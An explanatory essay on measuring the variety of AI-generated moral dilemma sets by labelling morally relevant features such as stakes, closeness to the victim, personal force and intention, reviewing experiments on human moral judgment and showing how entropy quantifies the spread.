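# Morally relevant scenario features as a measure of diversity in generated dilemmas

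## What a scenario feature is and why it can measure variety

A moral dilemma is a situation in which a person must choose between courses of action and has a moral reason against each one. For example, someone whose friend asks for an opinion on a poor piece of work can tell the truth and hurt the friend, or lie and spare the friend's feelings. If the person can honour both duties, the situation is not a dilemma. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applied this test automatically to dilemmas written by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The study encoded each dilemma's duties as logical statements and ran Z3, a program that checks whether a group of statements can all be true together. By this test, the duties conflicted in 77.7% of the dilemmas and were compatible in another 15.4%.

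A dilemma set is a collection of written moral conflicts that researchers use to test people or language models. Psychologists have long written such sets by hand, and some of the dilemmas are famous, such as the one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it towards one. This fame is a drawback when testing language models. The university news outlet UAB Reporter (2026) describes work on testing AI by the philosopher Joshua May, who points out that models have in effect memorized the standard test questions and the commentary on them, so researchers need new ones.

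Language models can write many new dilemmas at little cost. A generated dilemma is one that a language model wrote wholly or mainly by itself. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), researchers had three models write 600 dilemmas and told them to include people with conflicting interests and avoid an obviously correct answer. *C-VARC* (2025), a project on Chinese values, starts from written moral rules. Software picks out pairs of rules that appear to contradict each other, and a language model then writes a scene with two options, each following one of the rules and neither counted as the right answer.

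Researchers treat a model's answers to dilemmas as evidence of which values it puts first when it cannot satisfy them all. The literature review in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes that models show structured priorities in such conflicts, and that these priorities depend on how the researcher elicits them. The mix of dilemmas in the set therefore matters. Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty in 900 of 1,000 dilemmas. If nearly all of them concern a small lie to a stranger, the result mainly measures how the model handles that one situation.

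*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) aims to avoid a benchmark of ethical dilemmas that collapses into one "template" with superficial rewordings. But the usual evidence of variety concerns topics, values or wording. *D2VBench* (2026) bases its case for variety on an even spread over 158 value concepts and on a map of 2,500 dilemmas by meaning. Such maps rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Consistency Is Not Validity* used embeddings to compare generated dilemmas with dilemmas from the literature and found, with one embedding model, that both groups spread over about 22 independent directions of meaning. Readers cannot tell from that figure how many of the victims were strangers and how many were relatives.

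### The eight features

A scenario feature is a property of a situation that can change a moral judgment about it. A level is one value that a feature can take. For example, "stranger" and "family" are levels of the feature "relationship". Moral psychologists have found several features that affect people's judgments, and eight of them make a workable list.

Stakes are how much someone stands to lose, from minor (an awkward evening) through serious (a job) to grave (a life). Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the loss (fully, partly or not at all). Number affected is how many people bear the loss (one, a few or many). Relationship to the victim is how close the person deciding is to the person who would be harmed (a stranger, a friend or colleague, or a relative).

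Personal agency is how directly the decision-maker brings about the harm, whether with her own hands, through a device or another person, or by letting it happen. Intention is whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or only a side effect. A common test is to imagine that the victim escapes unhurt. If the good outcome would then fail, the harm was a means. Role obligations are duties that come with a position such as doctor or parent, and a scenario may contain none, one, or two that conflict. Uncertainty is how much the decision-maker knows about the facts and the results. She may be sure, know only the probabilities, or be guessing.

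Some of these features are closely related. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), researchers labelled 135 dilemmas from Reddit for severity, defined as how serious the stakes are for the people involved, whoever is at fault. An earlier version of their scheme also rated reversibility, among other properties, but they dropped those ratings, mainly because most of them rose and fell with severity. This is perhaps to be expected in everyday dilemmas, since the worst losses are often permanent. But deleting someone's only photograph of a holiday is a small loss that nobody can repair, and a wrongly frozen bank account may be a serious one that a phone call can fix. A language model can write either kind of dilemma on request, which is a reason to keep both labels for generated dilemmas.

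### One case, labelled

A hospital pharmacist learns that her brother, a nurse, takes painkillers left over from patients. Should she report him?

Labeling this dilemma requires first deciding who the victim is. If she reports, her brother suffers. If she stays silent, patients may be harmed, or he may be harmed in another way. A simple rule is to label the harm that would follow from the action named in the question, which here is reporting.

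| Feature | Label | Ground in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Unstated | Nothing on which drug it is or what a report would cost him |
| Reversibility | Unstated | Nothing on whether he could later return to work |
| Number affected | One | The brother; the text mentions nobody else whom a report would hurt |
| Relationship to the victim | Family | "Her brother" |
| Personal agency | Through others | She reports, and the hospital decides what to do |
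| Intention | Unstated | No word on whether the thefts could stop without his losing anything |
| Role obligations | Two in conflict | Pharmacist and sister, though the text mentions no rule on reporting |
| Uncertainty | Sure of the facts; results unstated | "Learns" |

Three of the eight labels are "unstated", and so is half of a fourth. This is common in short dilemmas, and it matters for testing because a reader who pictures stolen morphine is answering a different question from one who pictures two headache tablets. The same may be true of two language models. "Unstated" therefore has to be its own level, which labellers record instead of guessing the missing detail.

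Changing one feature at a time shows how each affects the dilemma. If a nurse whom the pharmacist has never met replaces the brother, family loyalty is no longer a factor, and the only question is whether taking leftovers deserves a report at all. If a report would bring the brother only an informal warning, many readers will wonder why she hesitates. Her hesitation is easy to understand if he would go to prison. Reporting him may be the kindest thing she can do if the hospital treats and reinstates staff who steal drugs. If it bars them from nursing for life, she has to weigh a permanent loss against a habit that he might give up.

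The other features work the same way. If a report would expose six nurses who all take leftovers, she must ask whether six people should lose their jobs over a practice that everyone on the ward tolerates. If an audit will expose her brother unless she alters the stock record, protecting him requires falsifying the record, where before she only had to stay silent. His punishment is a side effect of her report if the hospital could stop the thefts by locking a cupboard, but it is the means if she reports him so that his punishment will frighten the others. If she is a florist with no post at the hospital, she no longer has a professional duty. And if she has only a rumour from a colleague who dislikes him, she must first decide whether to look into it, and reporting comes later, if at all.

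### Why topics and words are not enough

In a second dilemma, the bookkeeper of a fishing cooperative discovers that her son, who works on the quay, takes home fish that buyers have left behind, and she must decide whether to report him. This text shares few content words with the hospital dilemma. A topic count would record two topics, and embeddings would probably place the texts well apart. But every label in the table stays the same: one relative, harm through others, a professional duty against a family one, facts that are certain, and the same gaps. A thousand dilemmas built on this plan, each in a different trade, would look varied but test the same conflict.

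Dilemmas with nearly identical wording can also differ in a morally relevant feature. For example, one copy of the pharmacist's case could add the sentence "The hospital can reinstate him later", and a second copy could add "The hospital can never reinstate him later". Because the copies differ by only one word, software that removes near-duplicates might well delete one of them. The set would then lose its only comparison that isolates reversibility.

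Existing test sets contain both patterns. The medical dilemmas in *CORDA* (2026) include a surgeon who could sacrifice one patient to save five, and its dilemmas about scarce resources include an overcrowded lifeboat from which someone must go overboard. These cases belong to different categories but are morally similar, except that a surgeon has a duty to a patient. The similarity is deliberate, because *CORDA* tests whether models apply a rule consistently when the context changes but the moral structure stays similar.

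*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates wording from substance more strictly. The study independently varied each scenario's wording, its gravity and whether it was ambiguous. Five paraphrases changed the words but kept every morally relevant feature and every number constant. Five steps of escalation raised one morally relevant quantity, such as the price of an unneeded extra in a sales scenario, which went from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension. Combining each paraphrase with each step gave 25 versions, and in the ambiguous condition the researchers put each version to a model 100 times. Answers should hold steady across the paraphrases and move in one direction as the price rises. A measure based on wording would count the paraphrases as variety, although they add none to a moral test.

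Keeping a dilemma's substance constant takes work. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added irrelevant details to dilemmas to test whether models lost track of the problem. Every addition had to preserve the morally relevant structure, since otherwise a changed answer might be a correct response to a changed case. Two experts checked 30 of the altered texts and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

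### The argument from moral multidimensionality

In a *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, give the general reason for attending to features. May, a co-author, helped the UAB Reporter explain their argument. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Good performance is weak evidence of competence if the system was trained on the answers. Evaluations must also deal with "moral multidimensionality", the dependence of a moral judgment on many aspects of its context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. So the group proposes that testers vary a range of parameters in each question,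 some morally relevant and some not, and see which ones change the answer.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, take up this call and give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for their own child. The drug is equally illegal and the illness equally severe in both versions. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, likewise count identifying the relevant features and weighing them properly as parts of moral competence.

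Haas and colleagues argue for varying a question and watching the answer. That argument does not itself cover how to measure the variety of a dilemma set, but a short inference connects the two. If competence consists partly in responding to relevant features, then a set in which some feature never varies cannot test the response to that feature, however many dilemmas it holds.

### The proposal

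The proposal is that researchers write an annotation scheme, which lists features and their levels and gives rules for deciding doubtful cases. They then label every dilemma in the set on every feature, with "unstated" allowed as a label, and count how many dilemmas fall on each level and in each cell, a cell being one combination of levels such as "family, grave, irreversible". These counts are the set's feature distribution. Other things equal, a set is more diverse when its dilemmas occupy more levels and cells and are spread more evenly over them. Researchers should report the counts alongside measures of topic and wording, because the hospital and the quay do differ, and a model may treat theft of drugs and theft of fish differently for reasons that the eight labels don't record.

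This measure is a suggestion based on existing practice, not an established metric. It resembles measures used for synthetic data, the texts that language models write for training or testing other models. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes "attribute" measures of diversity, for which someone picks properties that matter in a field, labels each text for them and examines how well the texts cover them. For example, researchers have sorted solutions to programming puzzles by the skills each solution uses. The survey concludes that general measures of textual similarity work almost anywhere but often miss the features of interest in a particular field. Attribute measures can capture those features, but they require someone to design them by hand and label the texts accurately, which is difficult and can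 be expensive.

The nearest precedent comes from personality testing. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce variants of 20 police scenarios written by experts. To avoid stereotyped variants, they broke the scenarios down into attributes, including urgency, threat level, ambiguity and authority relations, and sampled combinations of values to cover them uniformly. They report figures for variety of wording and meaning, and an appendix gives diversity indices for each attribute. This is very close to the measure proposed here, but each scenario offers six reasonable responses that stand for six personality traits, so the set measures personality more than the handling of moral conflict. Some of the attributes, such as time of day, are also not moral features.

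The most serious objection is that the list leaves out morally relevant features. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) call this the feature problem in *Position*, a paper on gaps in the evaluation of moral reasoning. They say nobody has a general method for working out which aspects of a situation are morally relevant, so evaluations cover only the features their designers thought of. Counting features has the same problem, since the eight labels don't cover consent, promises or what people deserve. If the pharmacist had sworn to her brother that she would never tell, her choice would be harder, but the table would not change.

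## Evidence that the eight features change people's judgments

Counting dilemmas by feature makes sense only if the features affect moral judgment. Psychologists test this by writing versions of a dilemma that differ in one respect and comparing people's answers. The evidence is stronger for some of the eight features than for others. People respond strongly to their closeness to the victim and to the combination of physical force and intention, and less strongly to the number of people affected. Role obligations also affect how wrong an act seems. Experiments on stakes have produced conflicting results and provide only indirect evidence about reversibility, and there is little evidence that uncertainty affects judgment.

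Wording can change people's answers even when the situation stays the same, so a change in answers is not enough to show that something is a moral feature. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked people to resolve dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die. Half of the participants read a version phrased in terms of killing, and the other half read one phrased in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the phrasing strongly influenced the answers. "Kill" and "save" are properties of the text, not the situation, so they don't belong in an annotation scheme for moral features. They still matter to anyone who writes the versions, because if an author changes the victim from a stranger to a brother and also changes the verb, nobody can tell which change affected the answers.

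### Stakes and reversibility

People usually condemn an act more when it does more damage. In *Specks of Dirt and Tons of Pain*, Rottman and Young (2019) tested how far this holds. Over three studies, 426 adults judged harms and purity violations (acts that people find disgusting or degrading). The researchers described each act in a small and a large dose, using the same terms for harms and purity violations, such as "occasionally" and "regularly". The dose affected judgments of harm more than judgments of impurity, so even for simple wrongs, the effect of the stakes depends on the kind of wrong.

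Dilemmas are more complicated because somebody loses whichever option the decision-maker takes. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 94 English participants four versions of the trolley problem. In two versions the participant could flip a switch to divert the train, and in the other two they could push a large person off a footbridge to slow it. The train would either kill anyone it hit or injure them severely without life-changing consequences. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable and how likely they were to do it themselves. Severity made no significant difference to either estimate, among these participants or among another 94, all culturally Chinese, who read the scenarios in Mandarin.

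Jiang and Harvey had expected deaths to arouse more emotion than injuries and so make people more reluctant to act. They cite two earlier experiments that also found no effect of severity, one comparing death with paraplegia and the other comparing death, lost limbs, broken bones and bruises. They also mention that the theory of universal moral grammar predicts this result. According to the theory, people classify acts by unconscious rules that prohibit battery as well as homicide, so replacing a death with an injury should not matter. Trémolière and De Neys (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Methodological concerns in moral judgement research: Severity of harm shapes moral decisions*.

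Jiang and Harvey may have found no effect of severity because they changed it for all six people at once. Participants chose either between one death and five deaths or between one injury and five injuries, so those who compared the two sides had no reason to answer differently. By contrast, hardly anybody would push one person to their death to spare five people a bruise. The result is evidence against an effect of the overall level of harm, but it leaves open whether people respond to a difference in severity between the two sides.

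The same experiments varied reversibility along with severity, so they give little evidence for or against reversibility as a separate feature. They compared death with an injury that has no life-changing consequences, and a lost limb with a broken bone. In both comparisons, the permanent harm is also the more severe one. A direct test would need matched pairs, such as the two copies of the pharmacist's case that differ only in whether the hospital can reinstate her brother.

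### Number affected and relationship to the victim

In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) used one questionnaire about two dilemmas to compare many possible influences on university students' judgments. Kinship was among the three most important. They called it "inclusive fitness", a term from evolutionary biology for the advantage an organism's genes gain when it helps its relatives. The number of individuals also mattered, but less.

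*Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy, Oullier and colleagues, 2013) tested both features on one set of dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned 240 students to eight groups of 30, and each group answered 15 moral dilemmas in one of eight versions. In four versions, the victim had no tie to the participant, and the number of people who would benefit ranged from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands. In the other four, the number stayed constant, and the victim ranged from a parent, sibling or child to someone unknown, such as the baker. After each dilemma, the students answered yes or no to whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it.

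When the fewest people would benefit, students judged the sacrifice acceptable 35% of the time and said they would make it 47% of the time. When the most would benefit, these figures rose to 50% and 63%. Each step up in the number of beneficiaries multiplied the odds of a "yes" (the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no") by about 1.19 on both questions. The results show that number had a statistically significant effect on both answers, which contradicts the statement in Tassy and colleagues' abstract that it influenced neither.

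Closeness had a larger effect, especially on what students would do.

| Possible victim | Found the sacrifice acceptable | Would make it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| Cousin, uncle or similar | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend or relation | 43% | 49% |
| Unknown person | 50% | 58% |

Replacing a parent, sibling or child with a stranger raised willingness to act by 28 percentage points. Increasing the number of beneficiaries from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands raised it by only 16 points, although anyone who simply added up lives would give this change far more weight than the first. Most of those 16 points came from the first step above "fewer than four", which suggests that coarse levels such as "a few" and "many" lose little information. The paper's tables for number and closeness seem to have swapped captions, but the version letters show which figures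 belong to which feature.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the rule used for the pharmacist's case, which labels only the harm that would follow from the action named in the question. Tassy and colleagues varied the number of people who would be harmed if the participant did nothing, so the rule would give all four of their versions the same label for number affected. A scheme should therefore record stakes and number twice, once for the harm of acting and once for the harm of not acting. Readers could then also see whether a dilemma resembles Jiang and Harvey's, in which the two harms were always equally severe.

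*Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations* (Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues, 2019) found that closeness had no effect on the share of altruistic choices. Its 200 participants, mainly students, responded to short stories in which a person must choose between helping someone and pursuing his or her own interest. Half the stories involved someone close, such as a partner or father, and half involved someone distant, such as a cashier. The researchers had expected fewer altruistic choices towards the distant people because an earlier laboratory study had found this.

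The close and distant people appear in different stories, which weakens this null result. In one story, a friend who feels unwell wants company during the football World Cup final. In another, a cashier gives two euros too much change. Returning two euros is a smaller sacrifice than missing the final, so the stories differ in the size of the sacrifice as well as in who benefits. The group also selected its final 40 stories partly by how often people answered altruistically, which may have made those rates more similar for close and distant people. Tassy and colleagues changed the victim within the same story, so their experiment is the better test of closeness.

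### Agency and intention

The personal agency label covers two contrasts that affect judgments differently in experiments. The first, between doing harm and letting it happen, had a significant but weak influence in the questionnaire by Petrinovich and colleagues. In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) found that it had no effect when participants judged both options together. Dilemmas usually present both options together, so this contrast may matter less in a dilemma set than when people judge a single act.

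The second contrast is between harming someone with one's own body and harming them through a device. In *Pushing moral buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) said that an agent uses personal force when the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim, as in a push. Two experiments showed that personal force influences judgment separately from physical contact and distance. Two more experiments also varied intention.

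The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes some of the cases, in which a man called Joe can stop a runaway trolley. Students judged Joe harshly when he used his own force on the victim and intended to use him to stop the trolley. They judged Joe less harshly when he killed the victim by diverting the trolley with a switch, or when he accidentally knocked the victim off a bridge on his way to a switch, even though the knock also involved his own force. The researchers concluded that the effect of personal force depends entirely on intention.

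An interaction like this makes averages misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that personal force lowers approval by 30 points when the harm is a means and has no effect when it is a side effect. A dilemma set with equal numbers of each would show an average effect of 15 points, which is wrong for every dilemma in it. A set with only side effects would show no effect of force, however sensitive people or models were to force when the harm is a means. A set therefore needs dilemmas with all four combinations of force and intention, not just both levels of each.

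The classic comparison between the switch and the footbridge covers only two of these cells. Pushing someone off the footbridge involves personal force and uses the victim as a means, while flipping the switch involves neither. In Jiang and Harvey's comparison, the difference between the two actions accounted for about 10% of the variation in the English answers and 4% in the Chinese ones. Both effects were statistically significant, but because force and intention changed together, the design cannot show how much each contributed.

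The largest dilemma set built around intention is Lotto and Sarlo's *A New Set of Moral Dilemmas* (2014). It contains 60 dilemmas in which one person's death would allow more people to live. In 30 of them the death is a means, as in the footbridge case, and in the other 30 it is a foreseen side effect, as in the switch case. The decision-maker's own life is at risk in 15 dilemmas of each group. For every dilemma, Lotto and Sarlo recorded whether people would accept the proposed solution and how long they took to decide. People also rated how morally acceptable the solution was, how pleasant or unpleasant they felt while deciding, and how calm or agitated they were.

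The norms come from 120 undergraduates. Both the type of dilemma and the risk to the decision-maker affected most of these measures. The effects held across both participants and dilemmas, so a few unusual stories are unlikely to have produced them. This is good evidence that intention matters, but dilemmas modelled on the footbridge may also involve physical force. Given the experiments by Greene and colleagues, a user of the set would want to label force separately.

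Intention and force both influence people's moral judgments, but people tend to consider force morally irrelevant. Cushman and Greene (2011) point out that people often mention intent when they justify their judgments, and that their judgments generally agree with the principle that intent matters. People also judge it worse to push someone in front of a train than to flip a switch that drops the person there, but they would not defend that distinction. An AI system that judges the push more harshly therefore matches human intuition but responds to a feature that people reject on reflection. Anyone testing the system has to decide in advance whether such a response counts for or against it.

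People may dislike direct harm because they picture the victim's suffering more vividly, or because they recoil from the action itself. Someone who reads about a stabbing, for example, may react to the victim's pain or to the act of driving in a knife. Experiments by Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) indicate that expected suffering and aversion to the action each make a large, separate contribution to this dislike. This supports labelling agency (how the harm happens) separately from stakes (how bad it is), because an agency label would add little if the dislike came only from picturing the suffering.

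### Role obligations

*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) argues that each relationship carries its own expectations, and that people judge an act by the expectations it violates. In the paper's example, someone could easily feed a hungry person and does not. Most people will blame her severely if the hungry person is her child, but probably not if she owns a restaurant and the hungry person is a customer who cannot pay.

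They tested the idea in two stages. First, 423 Americans, representative of the country by age, race and gender, rated how far each of 20 relationships ought to involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy (one person having authority over the other) and sexual partnership. The relationship between boss and employee scored about 85 out of 100 for hierarchy and 8 for care. Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity and 25 for care. Then 1,320 other Americans each considered one of ten relationships and rated how wrong 12 everyday acts would be within it, such as walking away from a person who is crying or refusing a reasonable order.

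The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments. On their own, these expectations explained 30% of the variation in wrongness, while the unusualness of an act explained 8%. Closeness, mutual dependence and genetic relatedness did not significantly predict average wrongness. Reciprocity was the one exception. When the researchers compared relationships in pairs, differences in expected reciprocity were not associated with differences in how people judged violations of it. They suspect that their scale mixed exact repayment between business partners with mutual help between friends.

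In an *Author Correction* (2024), Earp and colleagues fixed a number of reporting errors, none of which changed their conclusions. They had found that people judge an act more harshly when it undermines several functions of a relationship at once, but the original article stated the opposite.

This is compatible with the experiment by Tassy and colleagues, in which closeness mattered a good deal, because the two groups asked about different things. Tassy and colleagues asked whom people would sacrifice, and a brother naturally counts for more than the baker in that choice. Earp and colleagues asked about several kinds of violation, and closeness does not make all of them worse. Ignoring someone's tears may be a serious failing in a spouse and a trivial one in a boss, whereas disobeying a boss may be serious and disobeying a spouse trivial. A single scale from stranger to family cannot capture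 both patterns, so an annotation scheme needs a label for roles as well as one for closeness.

Evidence from China also suggests that roles affect people's judgments. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked 454 Chinese adults to imagine being wronged by a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson, depending on their group. In one story, the participant does 80% of a job but receives only half of the pay from the other person. Participants judged parents most leniently and salespeople most severely, with a gap of between 0.3 and 1 point on a seven-point scale. A second study with 236 students used a wider range of wrongs and found a smaller difference. These students judged superiors most severely, at 5.61 on average, and parents again most leniently, at 5.37.

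These studies show that a role changes the standard by which people judge an act. They do not test cases where two roles conflict, as the pharmacist's duties to her employer and her brother do. A label that only counts roles ("none", "one", "two in conflict") would discard most of what Earp and colleagues measured. A better label would record which roles are present, such as "employee towards boss" or "parent towards young child", and note separately whether their duties conflict.

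### Uncertainty

Most of the dilemmas above state exactly what will happen, such as that the switch will kill one person and save five. In life, people usually have to act on probabilities. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied how judgments respond when an action changes the likelihood of harm or benefit, in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*. They point out that earlier experiments had considered only the size of such a change. The starting point may matter too. Raising someone's risk of death from zero to 25% increases the expected number of deaths by the same amount as raising it from 50% to 75%, but the first endangers a person who was safe, while the second adds to an existing danger.

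Research on gambles shows that people treat certainty and impossibility as special and pay less attention to differences between intermediate probabilities. This is a reason to expect them to judge certain outcomes differently from uncertain ones, and so to give "certain" its own level. The size of the effect on moral judgment, and whether three levels are enough to capture it, are much less clear than for closeness or force.

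Readers may also not believe everything a dilemma states. For example, a text may state that a man's body will certainly stop the trolley, but a reader may reasonably doubt this and refuse to push him for that reason. Greene and colleagues developed a method of controlling for people's real-world expectations in unrealistic dilemmas. A labeller records "certain" when the text states it, but if the story is implausible, the people who answer may be treating the outcome as a gamble.

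Uncertainty about the facts differs from uncertainty about the results. When the pharmacist has only a rumour about her brother, she does not know whether he has done anything wrong. The closest evidence concerns intent, meaning harming someone on purpose rather than by mistake. Rottman and Young note that earlier studies found intent highly influential in judgments of harm. A person cannot deliberately cause a harm she does not know she is causing, so what she knew must matter to such judgments. But this evidence comes from judgments of past acts, and the pharmacist has not yet decided what to do.

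### Judging, blaming and choosing

Researchers have asked participants different questions, and the effect of a feature can depend on the question. In the experiment by Tassy and colleagues, the number of beneficiaries had the same effect on judgment (whether the sacrifice was acceptable) and on choice (whether the participant would make it), but the victim's closeness to the participant affected choice more. Each step away from the participant multiplied the odds of accepting the sacrifice by 1.17 and the odds of being willing to make it by 1.49. When the victim was a stranger, more students would make the sacrifice than would call it acceptable. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, more students would call the sacrifice acceptable than would make it, so some evidently thought it was permissible but still would not do it.

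The wording of the judgment question also matters. Across all their moral dilemmas, Tassy and colleagues found that willingness exceeded acceptance, by 51% to 43%. Jiang and Harvey's participants instead rated the act's acceptability higher than their own likelihood of carrying it out, probably because they were asked how many other people would find it acceptable. Jiang and Harvey suggest that people like to think of themselves as more principled than others and so expect others to accept more. If this is right, "Is it acceptable?" and "Would most people accept it?" are different tests, although both appear to measure judgment.

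Effects on blame have to be tested separately from effects on wrongness. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, challenged the common assumption that terms such as "blame", "wrongness" and "permissibility" are interchangeable. They asked 660 people about the same dilemmas using seven different terms. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, mention an earlier experiment in which people judged acts more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Earp and colleagues measured how roles affect judgments of wrongness. Their example of the mother and the restaurant owner illustrates a plausible effect on blame, which they did not measure.

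Much of the human evidence therefore applies to one kind of question. Closeness to the victim has a large effect on people's answers to "Would you do it?" but only a modest effect on their judgments of whether a sacrifice is acceptable. If a language model is asked whether a sacrifice is acceptable and closeness barely changes its answer, this would not show that the model is more impartial than people.

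### Which features belong on the list

The eight features come from a research tradition and reflect the interests of the researchers in it. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007) names the groups led by Lewis Petrinovich, John Mikhail and Joshua Greene as the three most prominent in the early experimental work. Researchers who began with the philosophers' trolley problem varied what philosophers had argued about, such as whether a death is a means or a side effect. Petrinovich and his colleagues varied kinship and species because they wanted to develop an evolutionary ethics. A psychologist with a different theory would have written different dilemmas and might have found other features that change people's judgments.

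The eight features leave out some strong influences on people's judgments. In the questionnaire by Petrinovich and colleagues, the most important influences were kinship, whether the possible victims were human, and whether they were Nazis. The last two are not among the eight features. The Nazi result fits the earlier criticism that the list leaves out what people deserve, and it shows that this gap matters in practice. Species is easier to deal with, because it needs a label only when a set includes dilemmas about farm animals or pets. If every victim is human, the label would be the same throughout.

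The case for including risk to the decision-maker is even stronger. Lotto and Sarlo found that it affected most of their measures. Christensen and colleagues controlled four features in their own set. Personal force and intention are among the eight, but who benefits and evitability are not. Who benefits includes whether the decision-maker saves her own life, and evitability is whether the victim would have survived if nobody had acted. Two independent dilemma sets therefore support a label for self-interest, which is better evidence than there is for reversibility.

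A second complaint is that Tassy and colleagues, Petrinovich and colleagues, and Lotto and Sarlo all tested students, and that much of this research took place in Europe or the United States. Studies elsewhere have nevertheless found fairly similar effects. O'Neill and Petrinovich (1998), in *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions*, gave their dilemmas to Taiwanese students and found that the same dimensions mattered to them as to several American samples. In a much larger study summarised by Jiang and Harvey, people in all 42 countries ranked three trolley dilemmas in the same order of acceptability, although those in Eastern countries accepted sacrifice less often overall. A similar study in 45 countries gave broadly the same results.

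The size of an effect can differ between cultures. In an earlier study that Jiang and Harvey cite, 81% of Americans would flip the switch in the switch dilemma and 39% would push in the footbridge dilemma, compared with 52% and 22% of Chinese participants. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push, but the gap was 42 percentage points among Americans and 30 among Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey's own Chinese participants were also less willing than their English participants to act in the switch dilemma, but the two groups hardly differed in the footbridge dilemma.

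Culture can change the direction of a relationship's effect on judgments as well as its size. In their third study, Ding and colleagues compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. The Chinese judged wrongs by superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, but the Americans were harsher on parents. These results call for some caution because the Americans were on average 16 years older. The paper also prints the same confidence interval for a difference in this study as for a different comparison in the previous study, which used a different rating scale, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Earp and colleagues cite another study with a similar pattern, in which American wives felt that a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives felt the reverse. A dilemma about a man who must choose between his wife and his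 mother has the same labels in both countries, but the expected answer differs.

Cross-cultural studies of this kind address the complaint about participants better than the complaint about theorists, because they test features that researchers already had in mind in new places and cannot easily reveal a feature that nobody thought of. Asking people for their reasons can reveal such a feature. Jiang and Harvey report that, in an earlier study, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not flipping the switch was that they had no right to intervene. None of the eight labels records whether the decision-maker is entitled to interfere. A railway signaller on duty and a passer-by differ in their right to use the switch, but a label for role obligations captures the signaller's duty to act more easily than the passer-by's lack of permission.

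Another way to reduce the influence of theorists is to let participants' answers define the levels. Earp and colleagues did this for relationships by statistically grouping the 20 relationships according to what people expected of them. Theory still played a part, because the researchers chose which expectations to ask about. The four resulting groups were sexual relationships, relationships of unequal authority, dealings between equals, and family or other caring relationships. Parents and their young children fell into the unequal authority group with bosses and employees, while parents and their adult children fell into the family and caring group with siblings. An annotation scheme that labels both parent-child relationships "family" would miss this difference and treat a father's decision about his six-year-old as the same kind of case as his decision about his forty-year-old.

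## Calculating the spread of features and what a skewed set hides

If relationship and stakes both affect moral judgment, a test set has to vary the two independently. Counting the levels of one feature at a time cannot show whether a set does this. The invented set of 200 dilemmas below, labelled only for these two features, is an example.

| | High stakes | Low stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
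| Close victim | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Stranger | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A set of dilemmas can be balanced on each feature separately and still be skewed in how the features combine. Suppose half of the victims are close to the decision-maker and half are strangers, and half of the dilemmas have high stakes and half have low stakes. Someone who read only these totals would miss that 90% of the dilemmas about a close victim have high stakes, compared with 10% of those about a stranger. A language model could produce this pattern by, for instance, writing about a dying parent whenever the prompt mentions family and about a queue at the bank whenever it mentions strangers.

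### Entropy and effective numbers

Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains it for ecologists, who use it to describe the variety of species in a habitat. If the logarithms are to base two, entropy is the smallest number of yes/no questions that will identify a sampled species, on average. Its unit is the bit, and the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

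where p is the share of dilemmas on one level and Σ adds up the terms for all levels. For relationship, both shares are 0.5. The base-two logarithm of 0.5 is −1, so each level contributes 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. One question ("Is the victim close?") settles the matter. Stakes also have an entropy of 1 bit, which is the maximum for a feature with two levels. A feature split 90 to 10 would have only 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guessed the common level would usually be right.

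The same formula gives the joint entropy of the four cells, whose shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Each large cell contributes 0.45 × 1.152 = 0.518 bits and each small cell 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.216 bits, for a total of 1.47 bits. Four equal cells would give 2 bits.

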